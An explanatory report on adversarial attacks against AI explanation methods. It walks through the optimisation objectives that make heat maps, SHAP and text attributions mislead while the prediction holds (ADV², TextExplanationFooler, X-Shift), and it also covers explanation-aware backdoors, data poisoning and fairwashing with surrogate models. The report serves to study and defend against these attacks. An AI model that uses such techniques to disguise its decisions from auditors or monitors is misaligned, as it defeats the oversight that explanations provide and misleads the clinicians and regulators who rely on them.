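# How attackers exploit fragile explanations of AI models

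## What explanation methods do and where an attacker can intervene

Many AI systems explain their predictions. A system that labels an image "malignant" or refuses a loan may also show what drove that output, such as a heat map laid over the image or a list of the factors that counted most. An explanation method is the procedure that produces this account from a model and an input. Doctors use explanations to decide whether to trust a system, developers use them to find errors, and auditors use them to look for signs of discrimination. Some security software also acts on them automatically, searching heat maps for traces of tampering. All of these uses assume that the explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and someone who wants to mislead can often make that assumption false.

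Suppose a model correctly reports cancer from a CT scan, but an attacker has altered the scan slightly. The change leaves the diagnosis the same but makes the accompanying heat map mark healthy tissue instead of the tumour. Pachl, Langer and colleagues sketch a case of this kind in *A View on Vulnerabilites* and point out that it could mislead a radiologist choosing where to take a biopsy. This would harm the patient, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack, because the diagnosis is correct.

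That case is hypothetical, but researchers have produced its ingredients. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, altered a picture of a benign skin lesion so slightly that it looked the same, and one common type of heat map changed drastically while the label held. Nor can anyone count on experts to spot the altered image. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, showed two radiologists 270 pairs of chest radiographs, and they identified the perturbed images correctly less than 44.8% of the time. (Noticing an altered image is a different task from noticing that a heat map makes no medical sense, which a good radiologist might still do.)

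### How the main methods work

Six methods recur in the research on attacks. A toy model helps to show how they differ. Let a lender score applicants by

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is years in the current job and $x_2$ is savings in thousands, and let it approve anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant with a new job and savings of 10 thousand scores 5, so the lender refuses.

The **input gradient** measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes a little:

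$$h(x)_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

For the applicant, this gives 3 for job tenure and 0.5 for savings. On an image, the same calculation scores every pixel, and the scores form a heat map. In deep neural networks, these maps tend to be noisy. Noppel's doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), compares the surface that the gradient describes to rough terrain with steep edges and valleys.

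A gradient measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. The applicant has spent no time in the job, so tenure added nothing to the score of 5. **Integrated gradients** deal with this by choosing a baseline input $x'$, such as an all-black image, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$h(x)_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

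With a baseline of zero for both features, tenure now gets 0 and savings get 5. The two numbers sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, and this holds for complicated models too.

**Grad-CAM** applies mainly to convolutional networks, which process an image through many small learned filters. Each filter $k$ produces an activation map $A_k$, a coarse grid recording where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient and adds the maps together:

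$$h(x) = \text{upscale}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A_{k,i}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cells in the grid. The standard version then discards negative values. The result is a smooth blob over part of the picture, and people find it easy to read, which partly explains its popularity: by Noppel's count in February 2026 the Grad-CAM paper had 36,871 citations on Google Scholar.

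These three methods need the model's internals, meaning its weights and the chain of computations from input to output. The other three can work from queries alone, sending inputs to the model and recording its outputs. An outside auditor usually has no more access than that.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple imitation of the model around one input. For an image it proceeds in four steps. It cuts the picture into segments, makes many copies with random segments greyed out, asks the model for the probability of the original class on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the answers:

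$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit gives more weight to copies close to the original, and the coefficients $w_j$ are the explanation. The formula $g$ is a surrogate model, a second model that imitates the first. By default, Noppel notes, LIME sends about 2,000 queries per explanation. Most of those queries are off-distribution points, artificial inputs unlike anything the model meets in use, and its answers there can be odd even without an attacker. When Noppel and colleagues tested black patches on photographs of faces, the model classified disproportionately many of the people as black-haired.

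**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the features. For every subset $S$ of the other features, SHAP asks how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ joins, and takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their real values and the rest take values from a reference sample, called the background data. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, so practical versions estimate the sum. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output on the background data.

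SHAP's explanations depend heavily on the choice of background data. If the lender compares the applicant with people who average two years in the job and 8 thousand in savings, SHAP gives tenure −6 and savings +1. If the reference group instead averages zero years in the job and 20 thousand in savings, tenure gets 0 and savings −5. The model, the applicant and the reference group's average score (10) are the same in both cases, but the blame shifts entirely from tenure to savings.

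A **counterfactual explanation** is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. The method searches for

$$x^{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{z}\; \text{dist}(x, z) \quad \text{such that the model decides } z \text{ differently}.$$

For the applicant, four more months in the job or another 2 thousand in savings would be enough to change the decision. The method chooses which to report based on how it measures distance. The search can use the model's decisions alone, without probabilities, although some versions of both SHAP and counterfactual search use a model's internals when they are available. An attacker runs nearly the same search to fool a classifier. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) remark in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* that the two searches differ mainly in purpose.

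The input gradient points to job tenure, integrated gradients point to savings, and SHAP points to either one depending on the reference group. These explanations differ even though nobody has tampered with anything, and each is correct for what its method measures. The disagreement helps an attacker avoid detection, because a user who finds an explanation surprising often has no single true explanation to compare it with.

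Researchers therefore usually compare an explanation with the one the same method gave before the attack. Three measures are common:

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank correlation compares the order in which two explanations rank all the features, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
- Structural similarity compares two heat maps as pictures, by brightness, contrast and spatial pattern, with 1 for identical maps.

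They can disagree about the same pair of explanations.

### Four places to intervene

An attacker can tamper with the input, the training data, the model, or the whole system that returns the explanation. The point of attack largely determines who the attacker could be.

The most studied attacks alter the **input**. The attacker either submits the input or intercepts it on the way to the model, and usually has to keep the change too small to see. The standard notation for this limit is $\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original input, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered input and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Other attackers may control only part of the input, such as a sticker in one corner of a photograph, or may need one alteration that works on every image. Pachl and colleagues found that most published attacks assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, its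 weights and the explanation method in use, which suggests an insider or a very capable outsider.

An attacker who supplies data but has no access to the model can poison the **training data**. This is the least explored route, and it looks hard to use against gradient-based explanations. Noppel describes a student project that tried to plant a hidden behaviour through data alone. It succeeded in some settings, but the attacker had to alter every training example, and training on a different model of graphics card stopped the attack. Later work by Achyut Hegde, Noppel and Christian Wressnegger applied data poisoning to LIME and SHAP.

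An attacker with access to the **model** itself can change its weights or train a replacement. Contractors who train models for others have this access, as does anyone who publishes a model for download. The altered model must still pass the buyer's tests. These may require accuracy close to an honest model's or, more strictly, agreement with the honest model on nearly every input, but neither test examines the explanations.

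An attacker who controls the **whole system** can give out explanations that don't come from the real model at all. Here the attacker is the operator, and the people misled are customers, regulators or auditors. A company with a discriminatory model can train fair-looking surrogate models, find the one whose predictions best match the real model's, and hand out explanations of that one instead. This is a form of fairwashing, which means using misleading explanations to present a discriminatory model as fair. The operator can also manipulate SHAP explanations through the choice of background data, since whoever runs the explanation method normally picks the sample.

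Noppel does not rank these four by strength, because an operator can overwrite any output but cannot tamper with the data that somebody else uses to train a model.

### What the attacker wants

Attacks also differ in what they do to the prediction and the explanation. Noppel sorts them by whether the attacker preserves, alters or ignores each one.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
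| Prediction-only | Altered | Ignored | A spam message rewritten to pass a filter |
| Explanation-only | Ignored | Altered | A heat map scrambled to make a tool useless |
| Prediction-preserving | Preserved | Altered | The CT scan with the misplaced heat map |
| Explanation-preserving | Altered | Preserved | A wrong diagnosis with a normal-looking heat map |
| Dual | Altered | Altered | Malware labelled harmless, with harmless features highlighted |

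An attack must change the prediction, the explanation, or both. The prediction-only row describes ordinary attacks on classifiers, which have a large literature; the other four rows involve the explanation. Names for these attacks vary between authors. For attacks that use a hidden trigger, Baniecki and Biecek list the dual version as a "red herring" and the explanation-preserving version as "full disguise".

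Unlike the other attacks, an explanation-preserving attack keeps the explanation as it was. A familiar heat map reassures people, which can help an attacker hide a wrong prediction. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a research prototype from a commercial vendor without knowing the model's specifics. The prototype's area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones, fell by 8.6%, while the heat maps stayed unaffected.

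When the attacker does alter the explanation, the goal can be more or less specific. A targeted attack forces one chosen explanation, such as a square in the corner of every heat map. An untargeted attack accepts any explanation far enough from the original, for instance one with a low top-k overlap. Noppel describes a category between these two, which he calls semitargeted attacks. Their goal depends on the input, such as inverting each heat map or erasing only the part that would expose a tampered patch. The type of attack matters when interpreting results, because it is generally easier to ruin an explanation than to replace it with a plausible one.

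### Accurate explanations as a source of information

An attacker can also benefit from an accurate explanation, a case that none of the attacks on explanations covers. The refused applicant learned that another 2 thousand in savings would reverse the decision, and could borrow the money for a week to get approved. A fraudster probing a bank's detection system can likewise learn what to change to avoid being flagged. Someone who collects many such explanations can build a working copy of the model (model extraction) or work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference).

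Pachl and colleagues separate attacks on explanations from attacks that explanations enhance, though they put some attacks that preserve the explanation in the second group. It is cleaner to divide attacks by whether they depend on the explanation misleading someone. This distinction matters for defence because making explanations harder to manipulate protects the radiologist but does nothing against the fraudster, who may even prefer a more reliable explanation.

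### How the field arose

Researchers attacked models' predictions before they attacked explanations. By the mid-2010s, they knew well that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Explanation methods were spreading at the same time, partly to address distrust of such networks. In October 2017, Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou posted a preprint, *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, which applied the same technique to explanations. Baniecki and Biecek credit it as the first adversarial attack on explanation methods. Attacks through altered models and fairwashing followed in 2019, and attacks on LIME and SHAP in 2020. In 2023, Noppel, Lukas Peter and Wressnegger published explanation-aware backdoors, in which a trigger in the input makes the model produce a false explanation that the attacker trained into it.

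Baniecki and Biecek's survey covered more than 50 papers. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") organised the attacks by the attacker's access and aims, and found that different authors used the same phrase for different ideas of robustness. It counted three places where an attacker can intervene and treated training data as an indirect way to manipulate the model, but Noppel's 2026 dissertation counts training data as a fourth place.

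Much of the evidence still concerns heat maps for image classifiers. Pachl and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications up to March 2024 and found only a few attacks on counterfactual explanations and little work on text, graphs or time series.

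## Small input changes that alter the explanation

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ returns the larger of two numbers, so its output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). Its input gradient is (1, 0) at the first point, where only $x_1$ affects the output, and (0, 1) at the second. Changing each number by 0.01 therefore moves all the importance from $x_1$ to $x_2$ without changing the output.

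Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero flips just as completely, from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.00), because the larger number stays larger along the whole line from the baseline. SHAP with a reference point of zero gives (0.505, 0.495) and then (0.495, 0.505). The ranking reverses here too, but the scores hardly change and are nearly tied both times. How fragile an explanation looks therefore depends on the method and on how one measures the change.

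### Why explanations jump

The max function is already a small neural network, because

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Image classifiers commonly use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and inside each region the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The gradient is the list of those weights, so it stays constant within a region and jumps at the border, although the output does not jump there. A deep network has a vast number of regions, so a small change to the input can move it into one with quite different weights.

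To find such a step, an attacker needs to know which direction changes the gradient fastest. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, answer this with the Hessian $H$, the table of a function's second derivatives. For a small change $\delta$ to the input,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $S$ is the model's score for the predicted class. In a linear model the Hessian is zero and the attack is impossible. The lender's gradient in the previous section was 3 for job tenure and 0.5 for savings whoever applied.

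The number of features matters as well. Consider a single unit, $S = g(w^\top x)$, with a curved function $g$ and weights $w$. A change $\delta$ alters each feature's gradient by the proportion

$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

If the attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, then $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ inputs, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$. This is about 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 388 for one of 224 by 224, so the same invisible change per pixel has about seven times the effect on the larger image. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the attacks were less effective on small CIFAR-10 images than on larger ImageNet images.

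A single unit cannot fully explain this fragility, though. The proportion above is the same for every feature, so a heat map of relative importance would not change. The direction that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most, which does not help an attacker who wants to keep the prediction the same. Both obstacles disappear with more units. The gradient is then a mixture of several weight vectors, and a change that acts mainly on one unit alters the mixture. Ghorbani and colleagues show for a simple two-layer network that the direction with the most effect on the explanation generally differs from the direction with the most effect on the score. They measured the angle between the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the fragility of explanations can be orthogonal to that of predictions.

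Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the same weakness in terms of the shape of the model's output. All the inputs that receive the same score form a surface, as points at the same altitude form a contour line on a map. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface. An attacker who moves the input along the surface keeps the output constant, and the gradient changes direction only where the surface bends. For the max function, the contour for an output of 1.00 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the two example points lie on either side of that corner.

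A corner has infinite curvature, so the mathematics needs a rounded version. Softplus is a smooth stand-in for ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

A large $\beta$ makes it almost identical to ReLU, and a small one rounds off the kink. For networks built from softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0).$$

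Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs with the same output, $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between $p$ and $p_0$. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires that the gradient never shrink below some fixed size in that neighbourhood and that the patch of surface be connected.

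The proof first bounds the Hessian by the product of the layers' weights and $\beta$. Because the gradient cannot be too small, this also bounds how quickly the direction perpendicular to the surface can turn, which limits the sharpest curvature. Adding up the turning along the path from $p_0$ to $p$ gives the result.

When softplus replaces ReLU in the max function, the sharpest curvature of the corner is about $0.71\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the corner gentler. At $\beta = 100$, the gradient still swings from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73) between the two points, but at $\beta = 1$ it barely changes, from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025). This is the reasoning behind smoothing as a remedy, which a later section assesses.

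The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It gives an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve, but does not show that any attack comes close to it. Because $C$ multiplies the weights of all the layers, the bound can be very large for a deep network. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar bound and call it suggestive, because such bounds are rarely tight in practice. The theorem also covers only the gradient, though the experiments suggest that other methods behave similarly.

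Researchers disagree about whether this fragility comes from the network or the explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute it to the network, arguing that the altered map correctly describes the model at the altered input (the section on testing discusses this objection). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many failures of explanations, including adversarial manipulation, to mathematical choices in each method. The max example partly supports both views. The kink belongs to the model, but SHAP averages across it while the gradient reflects only one side.

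### Driving an explanation away from the original

The first published attack on explanations needs no particular false explanation. It looks for the altered image whose explanation differs most from the original's:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the predicted class stays the same.}$$

$I$ is the explanation, scaled so that its scores sum to 1, and $D$ measures the difference between two explanations. The first constraint limits the change in each pixel value to at most $\epsilon$.

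The attack of Ghorbani and colleagues changes the image in small steps. At each step it computes how $D$ would respond to a change in each pixel and nudges the pixel in the direction that increases $D$. If the total change to any pixel exceeds $\epsilon$, it trims the excess. The model's label plays no part in choosing these steps. The attack keeps all the intermediate images and returns the one with the largest $D$ among those that the model still labels as before.

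In most attacks of this kind, the attacker must differentiate the gradient a second time to see how changing a pixel would change a gradient-based explanation. In a ReLU network, this second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it cannot guide the search. Attackers usually solve this by replacing ReLU with softplus during the search, then testing the finished image on the original network.

The choice of $D$ gives three versions of the attack:

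- The top-k version lowers the total score of the k features that were originally the most important.
- The centre-of-mass version moves the heat map's balance point as far as possible across the picture.
- The targeted version raises the total score inside a region that the attacker has picked.

In one targeted attack, the model correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the change to the image, but the explanation now marked a cloud above the truck as the most important region.

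The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet images, a pretrained network called SqueezeNet and three explanation methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. (DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference image and passes the difference back to the pixels.) For comparison, the team added random noise, moving each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 8$, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an average of less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 after random noise was added, for all three methods. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks were far more effective than noise and changed the model's confidence only slightly. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

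The 1,000 top pixels are only about 2% of an image at the usual resolution, and neighbouring pixels can trade places without changing the heat map much, so the result for random noise doesn't show that heat maps are useless without an attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that noise disturbed small areas of a map but left its overall shape largely intact. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks performed about equally well on top-k overlap and rank correlation, but the centre-of-mass attack produced the most noticeable changes. A low overlap score is therefore weak evidence that a human reader would draw a different conclusion.

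The attack also works on explanations that point to training examples. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction:

$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i).$$

Here $z_i$ is a training example, $z_t$ is the input being examined, $L$ is the model's error and $\theta$ is its weights. $H_\theta$ is again a Hessian, but over the weights. Only the first factor depends on the input, so the attacker needs just one calculated step rather than a long search.

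Ghorbani and colleagues trained the last layer of an Inception network on 1,000 pictures to tell roses from sunflowers. It reached 97.5% accuracy on held-out images. They then altered each of 200 test images to reduce the influence of its three most influential training pictures. At $\epsilon = 8$, on average only two of the five most influential pictures stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after had essentially no correlation. Random noise disrupted these explanations much less than it had disrupted heat maps, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 at a slightly larger size. In one case, the model's confidence that the image showed a sunflower increased, while the explanation listed pink and red roses as the most influential training pictures.

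### Forcing a chosen explanation

A targeted attack can even reproduce an entire heat map of the attacker's choosing. Dombrowski and colleagues start from an image $x$ and any target heat map $h^t$, and look for an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\big\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\big\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the model's output $g$ close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The loss is designed to preserve the probabilities of all the classes, not just the winning label as in the earlier attack. Unlike that attack, it doesn't limit the size of the change to the image, so the researchers had to check afterwards that the altered image resembled the original.

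They tested six methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. For each method, they ran the attack on 100 randomly selected images with VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier. The target in each run was the heat map of another image, so a picture of a dog might receive the explanation for a picture of a cat. The altered explanations closely resembled their targets by structural similarity, correlation and squared error. Every image kept its label, and the output vector typically changed by about 0.001. The attack worked about as well on three other network designs, and it also worked on CIFAR-10.

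In one demonstration, the heat map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". No one would mistake that for a real explanation, but it shows that attackers can do more than swap one natural-looking map for another. Placing a heat map over healthy tissue in a CT scan, as in the example that opened this report, would require far less control over the result.

The attacker must know the network's weights and the explanation method, and be able to differentiate through both. The attacker must also tailor the changes to each image separately.

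### Fooling the classifier and its explanation together

Heat maps once looked like a possible defence against ordinary attacks on classifiers. An image altered to produce a wrong label often produces a strange heat map too, and a person or a program might notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested whether an attacker could remove this warning sign. (This is a different team from the one behind the radiology study in the previous section.) Their attack, ADV², solves

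$$\min_x\; \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x), c_t\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{int}}\big(g(x; f), m_t\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \Delta(x, x_\circ) \le \epsilon.$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives the false label $c_t$, and the second is small when the explanation $g$ matches a target map $m_t$. The last condition keeps the image close to the original $x_\circ$. The attack is called explanation-preserving if the target is the original image's own heat map, and dual if it is any other map.

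The experiments covered four kinds of explanation: the input gradient, CAM, RTS and MASK. CAM is a predecessor of Grad-CAM that also combines the network's activation maps. RTS trains a second network to produce the heat map directly. MASK searches for the smallest part of an image whose removal makes the prediction collapse. MASK is awkward to attack because each explanation requires its own search, so ADV² alternates between improving an estimate of the explanation and improving the image.

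On two ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 test images each, ADV² produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of attempts, usually with a confidence near 1. An ordinary attack succeeded in 100%, so also trying to preserve the explanation barely lowered the success rate. These rates count only the label. To compare the explanation maps from before and after the attack, Zhang and colleagues divided the area highlighted in both maps by the total area highlighted in either. They treated an average above 0.5 as plausible, a convention borrowed from object detection, and ADV² exceeded it for all four explanation methods. On one classifier, it scored 0.65 with MASK and 0.93 with RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 for an ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of images that met both goals.

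One experiment tested whether prediction and explanation constrain each other by using target maps that had nothing to do with the picture, such as a rectangle or circle in a random place. The model still gave the wrong label in 99% to 100% of attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CAM maps differed from their random targets by an average of only 0.04 per pixel, and from the original maps by 0.50. The gradient maps were harder to change, with differences of 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the original. In a test on a competition-winning classifier for seven kinds of skin disease, the maps of attacked images had an overlap score above 0.62 with the original maps under every method.

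One detector simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes. In tests with MASK and RTS, it caught 75% to 99% of the ADV² images. When the team redesigned the attack to evade it, the detection rate fell to between 3% and 52%, and the heat maps were almost as convincing as before.

A weakness of ADV² is that an image made to hide the attack under one explanation method often fails to hide it under another. The numbers below are the average per-pixel differences between the heat maps of the clean and attacked images, so a lower number means the attack was better hidden.

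| Heat map seen by the user | Attack designed for gradient | Attack designed for CAM | Attack designed for MASK | Attack designed for RTS | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

An attack that fools MASK looks much worse under RTS than an ordinary attack does, but images designed to fool CAM remain partly disguised under both MASK and RTS. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each method captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour, which leaves the attacker free to disturb the rest. A second explanation method might therefore expose an attack, unless the attacker knows about it and searches for an image that fools both methods.

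There is a proven limit on how well an attacker can hide a changed prediction from integrated gradients. If the method uses the clean image as the baseline, the attributions sum to the change in the model's output, so their absolute values must add up to at least the size of that change. A large change in the prediction must therefore appear in the attributions, but the amount at each pixel can be very small. For example, a rise of 1 in the probability of the wrong class, spread over 50,000 pixels, averages 0.00002 per pixel. The proof also relies on a comparison with the clean image, which a defender normally does not have.

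Like the two earlier attacks, ADV² requires complete knowledge of the classifier and the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues suggested that an attacker without this knowledge could first train a surrogate model and attack that instead, but left the idea for later work. Attacks developed since then require less knowledge. The radiology team in the previous section attacked a vendor's prototype without knowing its specifics, and *eXIAA* (2025) presents a black-box attack on image explanations, which does not use the model's internals and can work with different kinds of model.

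### Text classifiers

An attacker on a text classifier has to replace whole words, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, and a reader may notice any replacement. But text also makes attacks easier in one way, because the attacker can search for replacements by trial and error, without gradients.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, built an attack called TextExplanationFooler. It first blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the explanation changes. It then works down the ranking, trying a set of synonyms that are the same part of speech and keeping the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted class. It may replace up to 40% of the words.

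The attacker sees only the model's outputs and the explanations that come with them, although *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) describes the attack as assuming full access to the model. This is an understandable mistake, because two of the three explanation methods under attack, the input gradient and integrated gradients, need the model's gradients. But the system's operator runs these methods, and the attacker only reads the results. An outsider can therefore carry out the attack on a service that returns an explanation with every answer.

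The team tested six kinds of network on five collections of English text: news articles, two sets of film reviews, Yelp reviews and a fake-news dataset. Besides the two gradient methods, it attacked attention weights, which measure how strongly a network draws on each word. The attack outperformed random synonym replacement in every combination. No network was clearly more robust for the gradient methods, but attention weights seemed to be more robust in transformers, the design behind modern language models. In BERT, a transformer, later layers were more fragile than earlier ones. Choosing the right replacement mattered more than choosing the right word to replace.

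After the attack, the correlation between the original and new explanations was −0.07 for one news item and 0.18 for a film review, where 0 means no relation. In the news item, the attack replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", and the classifier still labelled the text "World" with 97% confidence. However, the two names are not synonyms, and a changed explanation is less alarming when the facts in the text have changed.

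Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, tried to fix this. Their follow-up, TransformerExplanationAttack, takes replacements from a language model that reads the surrounding words. They also changed the measure of fragility so that it accounts for the size of the edit:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}}\; \frac{d\big[A(\tilde{s}),\, A(s)\big]}{d_s(\tilde{s},\, s)}.$$

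The numerator is the change in the explanation $A$ when text $s$ becomes $\tilde{s}$. The denominator is the change in the text, measured by meaning or by a language model's score for how natural the text is. A high $k$ means a slight edit changed the explanation a lot.

In their clearest example, a classifier labels the sentence "press the delete key" as negative with 99% confidence. The older attack produced "newspaper the delete key", which is nonsense, and left a correlation of 0.6 between the explanations. The newer one wrote "hit the delete key" and brought it down to −0.05. The sentence means the same, and the label held at 95%. (With only a few words to score, the correlation can swing a long way, so an example this short exaggerates the effect.)

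For most combinations of model, explanation method and dataset, the newer attack raised the estimate of fragility by 30% to 50% when changes to the text were measured by meaning, and by 50% to 150% when they were measured by naturalness. Part of the increase arises because the newer attack changes the text less, which makes the denominator of the estimate smaller. In another example, about Intel's wireless chips, both attacks lowered the correlation between the original and altered explanations to almost the same level, 0.27 and 0.28, but the fragility estimate $k$ was 20 for the newer attack and 4 for the older one, because the newer attack's wording was closer to the original.

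Attacks on text also carried over to unfamiliar systems to some extent. TextExplanationFooler's altered texts disturbed the explanations of other networks and other explanation methods more than random synonyms did, though much less than a direct attack. Ivankay and colleagues also compiled lists of replacements in advance, such as "decent" for "good" and "cinematographic" for "movie". Applying such a list requires no queries to the target system, and it still lowered the correlation. This is consistent with the poor transfer of ADV² between image explanations, because the text attacks succeed with any different explanation, while ADV² has to produce a particular one, which is far less likely to survive a change of method.

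When an attacker will accept any different explanation, success is hard to measure. An attack on a classifier succeeds once the label changes, but for an attack on an explanation the researcher must decide how much change is enough, as *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) points out for LIME. LIME's random sampling can also produce different explanations for the same text on two runs, so *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* examines how unstable LIME is without an attack, to set a baseline that attacks must exceed.

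### Vision-language models

In May 2026 the same kind of attack was extended to CLIP, a family of models that connect images with text. CLIP turns a picture and each of several captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and chooses the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. CLIP also divides the picture into patches, and the usual explanation is a heat map showing how similar each patch's embedding is to that of a given text.

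In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) present X-Shift, an attack that works because the prediction comes from a summary of the whole picture, while the heat map comes from the individual patches. One term in the attack's objective makes selected patches more similar to a text the attacker chooses, and another keeps the overall prediction from changing. In one example, CLIP still recognised a bench, but the heat map moved from the bench towards the background.

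X-Shift does not alter the model, and the paper says at one point that it needs no access to the model's parameters. But it does need gradients, which in practice an attacker computes from a copy of the model. This is easy for CLIP because anyone can download the weights. In the comparison with other attacks, no pixel value changed by more than 4/255, or about 1.6% of the brightness range.

The tests covered three versions of CLIP and three image collections. Overlap, the number of patches that both maps rank among the top divided by the number that either map does, ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, from 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and from 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. This means the two maps shared roughly 60% to 70% of their top patches on ImageNet and 84% to 93% on Flickr30k. So X-Shift moves part of the explanation, but most of the important patches usually stay important. This is much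 less than the arbitrary manipulation that Babadi and Karimipour claim in their conclusion.

The overlap was 0.59 to 0.86 when the altered images were run through a version of CLIP other than the one attacked, compared with 0.44 to 0.58 on the original target. Three other explanation methods also gave different maps after the attack, but these changes are hard to interpret because the methods come from an older generation of image classifiers and give blurry maps on CLIP even for clean pictures.

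Across the main tests, no caption's average probability changed by more than 0.004, but this does not guarantee that the predictions stayed the same. In the comparison with ordinary attacks, changes as small as 0.0014 accompanied a different label. That comparison checked the labels directly, on one picture for each of two CLIP versions, and X-Shift preserved both labels.

The ordinary attacks changed the heat map more than X-Shift did in all eight pairings. However, they also changed the label every time and could alter each pixel by up to half the brightness range, 32 times the limit for X-Shift. X-Shift therefore adds a way to change the explanation moderately with small pixel changes while keeping the label the same.

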